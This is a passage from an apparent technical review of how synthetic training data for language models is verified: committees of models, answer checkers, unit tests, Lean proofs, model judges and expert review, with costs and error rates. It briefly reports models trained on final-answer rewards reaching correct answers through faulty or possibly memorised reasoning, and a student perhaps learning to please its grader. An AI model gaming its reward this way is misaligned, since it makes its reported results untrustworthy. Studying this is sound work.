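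But the advantage is smaller than the number of options suggests. Going from four options per question to mostly ten should have cut chance agreement between wrong models from 33 to 13 per cent, but actual agreement fell only from 60 to 42 per cent. The two sets also had different questions and models, so the number of options may not account for the whole drop.

Many models can also give the same wrong answer because they make the same tempting mistake. In the coat problem, a model that assumes the two percentage changes cancel out will answer $80, whichever company made it. Random slips in a long calculation, unlike a shared misunderstanding, produce scattered wrong answers.

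### Choosing members for diversity

A developer can try to choose committee members whose errors are less alike. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best committee of a given size would consist of the most accurate models, so diversity matters only because errors are correlated.

They also calculate how much error remains in an unlimited committee of equally accurate models, even with the best possible way of combining their answers:

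minimum error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden variables that determine when each model fails. ρ is usually larger than φ, so the two aren't interchangeable. Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 on medical questions. At that value, a committee of models with 80 per cent accuracy has a minimum error of about 13 per cent. If ρ is 0.3, the minimum is about 6 per cent.

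Their selection method builds a committee one model at a time, each time choosing the model that adds the most new information about the correct answer. It needs a set of questions with known answers. On medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form, a committee of five chosen this way was wrong 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong 16.9 per cent of the time in one of the runs, so the four additional models improved accuracy very little.

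Favouring diversity too strongly made the results worse. A simpler method that penalised similar answers soon added models that were only 66 to 67 per cent accurate, and its error levelled off at about 17.3 per cent. The better method chose models from several families but kept their accuracy above 72 per cent.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to choose diverse committee members without needing to know the correct answers. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart. Text from models that write in similar ways compresses well together, because the compression program can reuse patterns from one response in the other. To remove the effect of length and choice of characters,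 they repeated the measurement with the bytes of each response in random order, and subtracted the part of the original result that this explained.

They scored all 501,942 possible committees of five and tested the 200 most diverse on ten benchmarks. The controls were committees of similar accuracy. An answer needed three of the five votes, and the committee gave no answer if none reached three. Results are per 100 questions:

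| Committees | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Similar accuracy, not chosen for diversity | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The diverse committees gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. If a pipeline stored these answers as reference answers, 13.6 per cent of them would be wrong instead of 15.1. The gain is modest, but it requires no labels, and the same measurements can be reused for many tasks. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers.

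The advantage of diverse committees depended on the voting rule. When an answer needed four of the five votes, diverse committees answered fewer questions, and their answers were no more accurate. A developer who already requires near-unanimity would therefore lose some data by choosing diverse members, without gaining reliability.

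## What do automatic checks catch and miss?

Adding models to a committee has limited value because models tend to make mistakes on the same problems. A program that runs code or compares answers doesn't share this weakness, but it checks only one narrow property of an item. The table shows how five kinds of automatic check apply to the coat problem, in which a price of $80 rises by 25 per cent and then falls by 25 per cent, to $75.

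| Check | What a pass establishes | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the final answer | The answer equals the stored one | An answer of $80 | Taking off 25 dollars instead of 25 per cent, which also gives $75 |
| Running unit tests | The program is right for the tested inputs | A program that returns the starting price | A program that takes off dollars instead of per cent, if the price before the cut is $100 in every test |
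| Computing the answer with a program | The answer is right for that program | A slip in the teacher's arithmetic | Wording that describes a different calculation |
| Checking a formal proof | The formal statement is true | An invalid step in the proof | A translation that takes the second 25 per cent from the original price, which makes $80 correct |
| Asking a model judge | The judge finds the item convincing | A missing starting price | An answer of $80, if the judge also assumes that the changes cancel out |

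### Matching the final answer

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99 per cent of the answers these checkers accept are correct. But they accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct.

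Checkers can reject a correct answer over a trivial difference. *TinyV* gives an example where the reference answer is "f(x) = 2 x" and the student writes "f(x)=2x". *Where the Verifier Fails* tested four widely used checkers on reference answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The strictest checker accepted 53.8 per cent of them and the most lenient 95.2 per cent. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of the answers. Developers can run this test on their own checkers without labelling anything by hand.

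A model can accept some of the correct answers that rules reject. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted 22.2 per cent of a sample of 50,000 answers, from many subjects, that Gemini 2.0 Flash had labelled correct. A model trained as a verifier accepted 78.7 per cent. The comparison doesn't measure false acceptances, because the sample left out answers that Gemini had labelled wrong. *TinyV* uses a small model only when the rules reject an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised student models' scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent longer. Because the small model can only turn rejections into acceptances, it may add false acceptances and can't remove any.

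Even accurate answer matching doesn't check the reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4B model trained with rewards for final answers alone. Four annotators examined solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and sorted the faults into six types. In one type, a bad method gives the right answer by coincidence, as when a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, the model makes an assumption that happens to hold, such as that a triangle is equilateral.

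A "miracle step" is a correct result that appears after confused working, with no derivation. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised these answers during its original training. They had it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of the problems with other types of fault. The difference is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it.

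Stronger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that the 4B model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, and perhaps for newer models.

Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the 4B model reached the right answer at least once on about 58 per cent of the problems, but reached it with sound reasoning on only 26.7 per cent. Mang and colleagues then trained it with a different reward, in which another model graded the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. The share of problems it solved with sound reasoning at least once rose to 62.6 per cent.

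### Running unit tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. It catches errors that affect that input and misses those that affect only untested inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number. Gupta and Joshi report that models' scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell by up to 28.9 per cent when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests.

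In synthetic data pipelines, a model often writes the tests as well as the programs. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied how the choice of tests affects the student. Their acceptance rule is:

keep the program if (tests passed / total tests) ≥ τ

Most pipelines set the threshold τ to 1, so a single failed test disqualifies a program. In most of their experiments, Gureja and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to write the problems, programs and tests. They usually trained a 7B student on 70,000 of the selected programs and a fixed set of 70,000 public ones. They trained each version three times and averaged its pass@1 over six programming benchmarks.

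They compared three kinds of test suite:

- For Minimal suites, the model saw only the problem and wrote at least three tests.
- For Structured suites, it also saw a candidate program and the Minimal tests, and aimed for eight tests that covered unusual inputs and untested parts of the program.
- For Contrastive suites, it saw several candidate programs and wrote tests that some of them would fail.

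With τ at 1, students trained on data filtered by Structured tests scored 3 points higher than those trained on data filtered by Minimal tests. Contrastive tests added 1 more point. The richer suites also contained more tests, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of test quality from that of the number of tests. Contrastive tests also carry a risk, because if every candidate program is correct, only a faulty test can make one fail.

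A separate experiment varied the number of tests from one to four while keeping the instructions the same. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. Based on a model's difficulty ratings of the surviving problems, each additional test removed mostly hard ones.

Faulty tests could explain this. Suppose that 5 per cent of tests are wrong for easy problems and 20 per cent for hard ones. A correct program for an easy problem then passes one test 95 per cent of the time and four tests 81 per cent of the time. For a hard problem, the figures are 80 and 41 per cent. Going from one test to four therefore discards about half of the correct programs that pass one test for hard problems, but only about a seventh for easy ones.

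Losing hard problems lowers student models' scores. When Gureja and colleagues set the mix of difficulty directly, students trained on 40 per cent hard and 20 per cent easy problems scored 6 points higher than students trained on 20 per cent hard and 40 per cent easy. Both groups trained on programs that had to pass only 60 per cent of their tests.

### Relaxing the threshold

Lowering τ keeps more correct programs that failed a faulty test, but it also keeps more wrong ones. Gureja and colleagues tried six values from 0.1 to 1 with the same amount of training data. Values of 0.6 to 0.8 gave the best results in most programming languages, and did better than requiring a perfect score.

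Whether relaxing the pass-rate threshold τ helps depends on the tests. On LBPP, one of the harder benchmarks, lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 raised the score by 1 point with Structured tests and lowered it by half a point with Minimal ones. The threshold is also crude for small test suites. A τ of 0.7 allows two failures in a suite of eight tests but none in a suite of three, because passing two of three gives a pass rate of only 0.67.

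Using tests from three models instead of one raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript. The number and complexity of the tests were the same in both versions, so variety alone seems to help little on average.

Model judges did about as well as the Structured tests and better than the Minimal ones. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each picked a program they considered correct from several attempts at each problem, without running any of them. The two judges' selections overlapped by 49 per cent, while each judge's overlapped with the Structured tests' by about 33 per cent. Tests and judges therefore seem to catch different errors, which is a reason to combine them.

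All these filters change the mix of problems as well as the quality of the programs. To isolate the effect of quality, Gureja and colleagues took 41,000 problems for which they had both a passing and a failing program. The passing programs passed 85 per cent of their tests on average, and the failing ones passed 5 per cent. Students trained on the passing programs scored 3 points higher than students trained on the failing ones.

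Correctness therefore matters, but a 3-point drop is surprisingly small for training on programs that failed nearly every test. Both training sets also contained public programs, which probably made the drop smaller. The experiment also left out problems that the teacher always or never solved. Removing hard problems could easily cancel a 3-point gain, which may be what happened when Guha and colleagues filtered by tests.

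Gureja and colleagues advise relaxing the threshold for the share of tests a program must pass, but they used only supervised fine-tuning. Their advice may not apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a threshold of 60% (τ = 0.6) would give a program that failed a third of its tests the same reward as a correct one.

### What programmers found in the tests

To see how good the synthetic tests were, Gureja and colleagues had programmers review 300 Python items with Minimal tests. The tests had accepted 200 of the programs and rejected 100. Junior experts assessed the tests and wrote more, which two senior experts then corrected and extended.

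Only 21 per cent of the test suites were both correct and complete. Another 53.6 per cent were correct but left important cases untested. The junior experts' tests accepted 49 per cent of the programs that the synthetic tests had rejected.

Agreement between the synthetic and expert tests was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.07. If both figures are based on the same expert tests, only about 57 per cent of the programs accepted by the synthetic tests passed the expert ones, compared with 49 per cent of those rejected. Faulty tests don't explain most of the disagreement, because κ was still only 0.09 for suites the experts confirmed as correct.

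Junior and senior experts agreed much better, with a κ of 0.77, but some of that agreement arose because the seniors started from the juniors' tests. The review also covered only the weakest of the three kinds of test suite, and the richer kinds would probably have done better.

### Computing the answer

A program can supply the answer to a problem as well as check it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had a language model turn existing benchmark problems into three parts: a question template with blanks, a generator that picks suitable values for the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. For the coat problem, the blanks would be the price and the two percentages, and the program would compute:

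answer = price × (1 + rise/100) × (1 − cut/100)

Once the three parts pass their checks, the only cost of each new problem is running the code. Writing the parts cost about $100 for all 1,319 problems in GSM8K and about $11 for each AIME problem. Cheng and colleagues designed the method to refresh benchmarks whose questions have become too familiar, but it can also produce training data.

In the simpler version of VeRA, the new problems keep the original calculation and change only the numbers, names and wording. The program that computes their answers must return the known answer for the original numbers. This check catches many mistakes, but it can miss a program that subtracts $25 instead of 25 per cent. If the original coat cost $100, that program would correctly return $75, then label almost every other coat wrongly.

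Such mistakes seem to be rare. Six auditors with scientific doctorates solved 220 of these problems, from AIME and a similar benchmark, without seeing the code, and accepted all of them. Eleven only restated the original problem. Since the auditors found no errors in the other 209, the true error rate for new problems is probably below 1.4 per cent, or below 2.0 per cent if problems from the same program count only once.

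### Checking an answer that nobody knows

The second version of VeRA changes the calculation to make the problem harder, so there is no known answer to compare with. Cheng and colleagues use a model judge instead. The judge sees the problem five times in random order, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one. The problem passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right. A verdict is right if it accepts the program's answer or rejects an altered one.

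This design protects against a judge that favours one verdict. A judge that accepts everything gets two of the five verdicts right, and one that rejects everything gets three. A judge that guesses at random would still pass 19 per cent of problems, or 3 per cent if all five had to be right.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two thresholds on 50 AIME problems that people had also judged:

| Verdicts that must be right | False acceptances | False rejections |
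|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 1 | 3 |
| Five of five | 0 | 14 |

Requiring a perfect score would have removed one more faulty item, but also eleven more good ones. Occasional judging errors explain much of this. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a good item gets at least four right verdicts out of five 92 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at four and left the remaining errors to human auditors.

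The auditors found far more faults than one might expect from this calibration. They initially accepted 1,733 (75 per cent) of the 2,299 harder problems that had passed the automatic checks, and repairs raised the total to 2,187 (95 per cent). Some answer programs mishandled special cases involving whole numbers or fractions. Some questions could be read in two ways, but the program computed an answer for only one. Some supposedly hard problems were trivial with the numbers chosen. A check on answers can easily miss the last two kinds of fault. The judge, GPT-5, had also written the programs, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

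The problems selected as hardest were more often faulty. For problems based on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad questions, the auditors initially accepted 63.5 per cent of ordinary candidates but only 54.0 per cent of those that a judge had picked as the hardest.

The automatic check probably also discarded sound problems that were too hard for the judge. In one set of runs, it rejected 44 per cent of the candidates whose programs had run without trouble. The versions of AMO-Bench that were meant to be harder were easier than the originals. On average, 16 models scored 44.6 per cent on them, compared with 31.8 per cent on the originals. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of the judge's limits and partly because a program had to compute every answer.

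### When checking is easier than solving

A program that checks a finished Sudoku only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, and confirm that the starting numbers are unchanged. A teacher model that can't solve the puzzle can still write such a program, so it can set problems beyond its own ability.

Some puzzles are no easier to check than to solve. In *RESYN*'s path puzzle, for example, the checking program has to find the lowest total itself. *RESYN* keeps a puzzle if a program can either check an answer without knowing the solution or solve the puzzle much more reliably than a model reasoning in words.

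The teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote eight puzzle programs for each of about 100 topics, and 418 programs passed the filters. One filter removed puzzles whose supposedly harder settings didn't lower the teacher's solve rate, a sign that the puzzle was trivial, impossible or broken. A 7B student then trained with three sources of reward. Scores are percentages on two sets of reasoning tasks, the second much harder than the first.

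| Source of reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Program that checks the student's answer | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| Reference answer computed by a program | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| Reference answer reasoned out by the teacher | 68.8 | 14.3 |

He and colleagues present this as evidence that checking is easier than solving. But on the first benchmark, rewards from checking programs did only 0.3 points better than rewards from computed answers, and both did about 6 points better than rewards from answers the teacher had reasoned out. This supports using code more than it supports checking instead of solving. On the harder benchmark, the source of the reward made almost no difference.

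A mistake in a checking program affects every problem that uses it. With about 16,000 problems spread over 400 programs, one faulty program spoils about 40 problems, but with 25 programs it spoils about 640. The student model also scored higher on the first benchmark with 400 programs (75.2 per cent) than with 25 (71.2 per cent), though probably more because the problems were more varied than because fewer were spoiled.

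### Checking a formal proof

Lean gives the strongest guarantee of the five checks, because it catches gaps in a proof that a human reader or a model might overlook. But the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the original problem, a weakness TheoremForge tried to measure with a committee.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. These counts don't give an error rate, because the variants repeat many of the same problems and some warnings are false alarms.

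Mistranslations can make a problem easier, harder or meaningless:

- One translation asked only for a proof of an inequality, although the original also asked when the two sides are equal. A prover could get full credit for half the problem.
- Another left out the condition that a space has finitely many dimensions, which the theorem needs.
- A third tried to define the smallest period of a repeating pattern by requiring that no smaller number be a period. In Lean, zero counted as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the "theorem" had a valid but worthless proof.

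Lean's arithmetic conventions can also cause errors. Besides the rule for subtracting natural numbers, which spoiled a translation in TheoremForge, Lean has a rule that dividing by zero gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a program to search for these cases. When a statement contains a division, for example, the program tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and warns the user if it can't.

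The original problem can also be wrong. One problem in ProverBench gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of an equation with two of the variables swapped. The claim is false, so a faithful translation of it has no proof. A pipeline that discards unproved statements would remove it, along with every true statement that its prover couldn't prove.

Formal proofs can be useful even when translation into Lean is unreliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a student's most common answer to a problem counts as correct only if a prover can prove it in Lean. About 84.5 per cent of the accepted answers were right. Students trained with rewards from this check did almost as well as students trained with known answers. In one case, they averaged 35.40 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 per cent.

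### Asking a model judge

Of the five checks, only a model judge can assess whether a question is clear and the reasoning is sound without first turning them into code or formal statements. It is also the least predictable check, because its error rate depends on where the answers came from and how hard the problems are.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that worked without reference answers. The judge rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. It also rejected 49.0 per cent of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. A judge may therefore perform worst when the teacher is strong and the problems are near the limit of what models can do, which is when a developer most needs it.

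Training a student model on rewards from a judge that makes too many errors can make the student worse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate had this effect, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved the student.

More checking can make a judge much more reliable. In a side study, Cheng and colleagues collected 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, with one correct answer per problem. They compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate between five copies of the model, each with a different task, such as solving the problem independently or testing extreme cases. An answer passed if at least three copies found evidence for it. The table gives averages over three runs.

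| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct (%) | 55.1 | 92.5 |

Debate worked much better here than in Laddha and colleagues' tests with small models. One difference is that each copy had to carry out a new check in every round instead of only responding to the others' arguments. The debate also used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from discussion. It still rejected more than a third of the correct answers, sometimes because the copies couldn't confirm a difficult solution and sometimes because they raised incorrect mathematical objections.

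## How reliable is expert human review, and what does it cost?

Researchers usually rely on people to find what an automatic check misses. Programmers found the gaps in the synthetic unit tests, and auditors with doctorates found the faults in VeRA's harder problems. Both studies used the experts' verdicts as the standard. But experts make mistakes too, and careful review takes so long that few developers could afford it for a whole training set.

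### What an expert can judge

An expert can see the mistake in a solution that takes $25 off the price of a coat instead of 25 per cent. Experts can also judge things that are hard to check with a program.

Human reviewers can check whether a problem makes sense. For *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) told teachers to reject impossible stories, such as one in which a child gives away more items than she has. A program would subtract the numbers and return a negative answer.

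Human reviewers can also check whether each step of an argument follows from the last. In an example from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at one point and then treated it as true everywhere. The human annotators caught the mistake, but a 36B model used as a verifier accepted the step.

Experts can also judge whether material suits its purpose. In *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer objected to a geometry solution because it presented vector products differently from how high-school courses usually do. This difference matters for a school test but much less for training a language model.

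### Two and a half hours per solution

*Hard2Verify* shows how much work it takes to check difficult proofs. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent olympiad problems, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions, and kept 200 of the solutions, which contain 1,860 steps in total. They hired 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went to one annotator, who labelled it with the official solution at hand, and then through three rounds of review.

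Grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution and review took 63. If the 63 minutes cover all three reviews, the whole set took 510 hours, which matches the reported total of over 500. Each step took about 16 minutes, and each solution would cost about $128 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. Checking 40,000 items this way, as many as SwS added to its training set, would take 102,000 hours, or about 50 people working full-time for a year. Most training problems are easier to check than olympiad proofs, but even a tenth of that time would be expensive.

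Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models against the human labels. These are some of the results:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4 | 10.1 |

The weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything. Newer models would probably catch more errors, since all of these date from 2025 or earlier.

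A pipeline usually has to accept or reject a whole solution. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps. GPT-5 accepted 36 of those and 10 of the 158 faulty ones, so about a fifth of the solutions it accepted contained an error. Although it rejected most of the faulty solutions, it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 63 per cent of the 158.

The step-level scores depend on a strict grading rule that counts any step building on an earlier mistake as wrong, even if its own logic is sound. One early error can therefore lead to a long run of steps marked wrong. A verifier that spots the first error can easily mark the rest, but one that misses it may miss the rest too.

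The human labels also have weaknesses. Reviewers checked existing annotations instead of labeling from scratch, so a confident first verdict could have influenced them. Annotators could use language models as aids, which may have made their labels slightly more similar to the models' verdicts.

### How often teachers agree

Reviewing school word problems is much cheaper. Christ and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write 3,012 word problems with solutions for US pupils in grades 3 to 5, and recruited 1,372 self-identified US teachers at $12 an hour to rate them. Two teachers rated each problem. If they disagreed on anything, a third teacher rated it too, and the majority decided. Each rating took about two minutes, so the teachers' pay came to roughly $0.90 to $1.20 per problem.

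| Question | First two teachers agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Can a pupil solve the problem? | 90.1 |
| Are the answer and reasoning correct and readable? | 76.6 |
| Is the problem appropriate for school? | 77.5 |
| Does it fit the intended part of the curriculum? | 75.3 |
| Does it meet all four criteria? | 65.5 |

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. If two raters each give the right verdict with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 90.1 per cent then implies an accuracy of about 95 per cent, while agreement of 65.5 per cent implies only about 78 per cent. A majority of three raters with 78 per cent accuracy would give the right verdict about 87 per cent of the time. These estimates are too high if raters share some mistakes. The calculation also assumes that each problem has a right verdict, which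 is doubtful for a question like whether a story suits a ten-year-old.

Christ and colleagues then had a model, Gemma 3 27B, rate every problem, and kept only those that both the teachers and the model had passed. About half of the problems (1,552) remained. Requiring both to pass a problem can only reduce false acceptances, but it leads to more false rejections.

The evidence for trusting the model comes from a test on 100 other problems. Two members of the research team, one with teaching experience and one an undergraduate studying education, agreed with each other on 76 per cent of them, and the model agreed with the two of them 75 per cent of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.34 between the two people and 0.30 between the model and the people. The model was therefore about as consistent with the people as they were with each other, but that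 is a low standard, because the two people would have agreed on about 64 per cent of the problems by chance.

Christ and colleagues also used Gemma to grade the models they trained on the surviving data. The share of a 12B model's problems graded acceptable rose from 63.9 to 85.9 per cent, but some of that rise may come from the model learning to write the kind of problem Gemma rates highly.

### When the verifier accepts and the teacher doesn't

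Nguyen and colleagues compared automatic acceptance with blind expert review. In their pipeline, the same model writes questions for Vietnam's final school year and, under different instructions, verifies them. Each question must pass three checks in a row, with up to three repairs along the way. They ran the pipeline with two models on the same 50 requests, and the verifier accepted 47 questions each time.

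Mathematics educators then reviewed 44 questions from one model and 39 from the other, without knowing which model had written them. The educators passed only 56.8 per cent of the first model's questions and 56.4 per cent of the second's. To pass, a question had to be correct, fit the curriculum, and score at least 4 out of 5 for both difficulty level and clarity.

The educators rated about 95 per cent of the questions mathematically correct. Most of the failures came from level and clarity, which the verifier was less able to judge, so the two-fifths failure rate overstates how often the verifier was wrong. A question that scores 3 for clarity may still be usable as training data.

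Faults in the problems themselves are more worrying. The educators raised 32 error flags, of which 14 were for an invalid problem statement and only two for a wrong answer. Those 14 flags are hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent correctness rate, which leaves only four or five incorrect questions among the 83. Several reviewers may have flagged the same question, or they may have judged the mathematics separately from the wording. Either way, a developer who filtered on the correctness rating alone would probably keep some invalid problems.

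The reviewers also missed things. The geometry question with the unusual vector products asks for the plane through a point and a line, and offers these answers among others:

- A: 5x − 2y − 3z = 0
- C: −5x + 2y + 3z = 0

The key gives A, but multiplying either equation by −1 produces the other, so both describe the same plane and the question has two right answers. Two reviewers rated it mathematically correct but failed it for clarity. The paper lists the question's faults as formatting and a missing or incorrect solution step. A sample question that Nguyen and colleagues use to illustrate the generator has the same flaw, since one option is e² − 1 and another is an unevaluated expression equal to it. A short program that compared the options would have caught both errors.

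### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Experts who write questions also make mistakes. The most closely examined case is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them academics and graduates. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, admitted only questions that leading models failed, and had reviewers with graduate degrees assess each one in two rounds. The paper describes the answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

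FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that it used one of its own agents together with independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent, and the other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse later released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The audit also advertised FutureHouse's agent, which is a reason to have the findings checked independently.

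The revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in which several experts checked each answer and the question's author could reply. The rate of expert disagreement was about 18 per cent, but it would have been 25 per cent if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. The counting rule may therefore explain more than half of the gap between 18 per cent and FutureHouse's figure. The paper also estimates a rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public set, based on a sample of 300 questions, after an earlier audit had led the team to remove or revise some questions.

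Phan and colleagues give good reasons for using several reviewers. In some cases, one reviewer confirmed an answer by finding a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. But contributors can defend a weak answer persuasively, so a process that lets them reply to reviewers may undercount errors. Phan and colleagues also explain that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily confirm. Such an answer may be true, but it makes a poor reference answer for training data if nobody else can check it.

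Even the lower estimates are high for questions that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. One reason is that Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. By comparison, *Hard2Verify*'s annotators needed an hour and a half for a first pass.

Second, keeping only questions that models fail favours wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly will seem to fail when the key is wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to find such questions, and about 13,000 got through to human review. Suppose 5 per cent of the attempts had a wrong key and no model matched one. All 3,500 would get through and make up 27 per cent of the questions that reached the reviewers. The errors in BIRD show that a human-made dataset can also be badly flawed when its questions are not expert-level.

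### How a data vendor reviews its items

Scale AI, which helped to build Humanity's Last Exam, also sells expert-written training data. In an undated account of its methods, it describes the following process for problems at doctoral level:

1. One expert solves the problem.
2. A second expert solves it blind, without seeing the first answer.
3. If the answers differ, the two discuss them until they agree.
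4. Another person makes a final check.

At least three people therefore handle every item. This is the company's description of its own product, and outsiders can't check its figures because the data is private. One figure is still informative because it is unflattering to the company. The final reviewers used to flag 9 per cent of items even after two experts had agreed on the answer. Some flags may have concerned wording or formatting, but two experts can evidently agree on a wrong answer.

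Scale AI says the figure fell to 1 per cent when the company added a debate between models before the final check. On its hardest private dataset, the debate caught 82 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 23 per cent for a single model. Across its tests, the debate also increased the share of correct answers that were wrongly flagged, by an average of 29 percentage points, so making the data cleaner also meant losing some good items.

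The most useful part of the process is probably having a second expert solve the problem without seeing the first solution. Like a committee model that solves the problem itself, this expert can't be swayed by a fluent wrong solution. None of these studies measured how often polished wrong solutions mislead experts. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in well-written solutions and comparing reviewers who solve the problem first with reviewers who read the solution first.

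### When expert labels should be the standard

Reliable labels require more than qualified reviewers. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were well qualified but had little time, and *VeriMath*'s educators knew the curriculum but overlooked a duplicate answer. An expert's verdict should overrule an automatic check when the expert knows the particular subject, has time to work through the whole item, forms a view before seeing anyone else's, and applies a written criterion that matches the data's purpose. At least one other expert should review the item independently in the same way, so that the developer can measure how often they agree. Where a program can settle a point, such as whether two formulas are equal, its result should overrule both experts.

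Disagreement between experts is useful information about an item, and a majority vote throws most of it away. The reviewer who found the decades-old paper might have lost a vote. The right response depends on why the experts disagree:

| Reason for the disagreement | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| One expert has made a mistake | Settle it with a calculation, a proof or a published source |
| The problem has two reasonable readings | Rewrite it and review it again, or drop it |
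| The experts apply different standards | Make the criterion more precise, or keep the separate ratings |
| Nobody else can confirm the answer | Don't use it as a reference answer |

If the experts still disagree after discussion, it is safest to leave the item out of RLVR training data. In a benchmark, the developer can keep it but should report scores with and without the disputed items.

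## How can automatic checks and experts share the work?

Experts would need about 100,000 hours to check 40,000 olympiad-level solutions, so a developer has to decide which items the experts see. Three designs are common, and a project can combine them.

| Design | What experts do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Check a random sample of the accepted items | Rare errors, and nearly all of the individual bad items |
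| Disagreement review | Settle the items on which automatic checks disagree | Items on which every check makes the same mistake |
| Expert-trained verifier | Label examples from which a verifier learns, or on which developers set its threshold | Errors unlike those in the examples |

### Auditing a random sample

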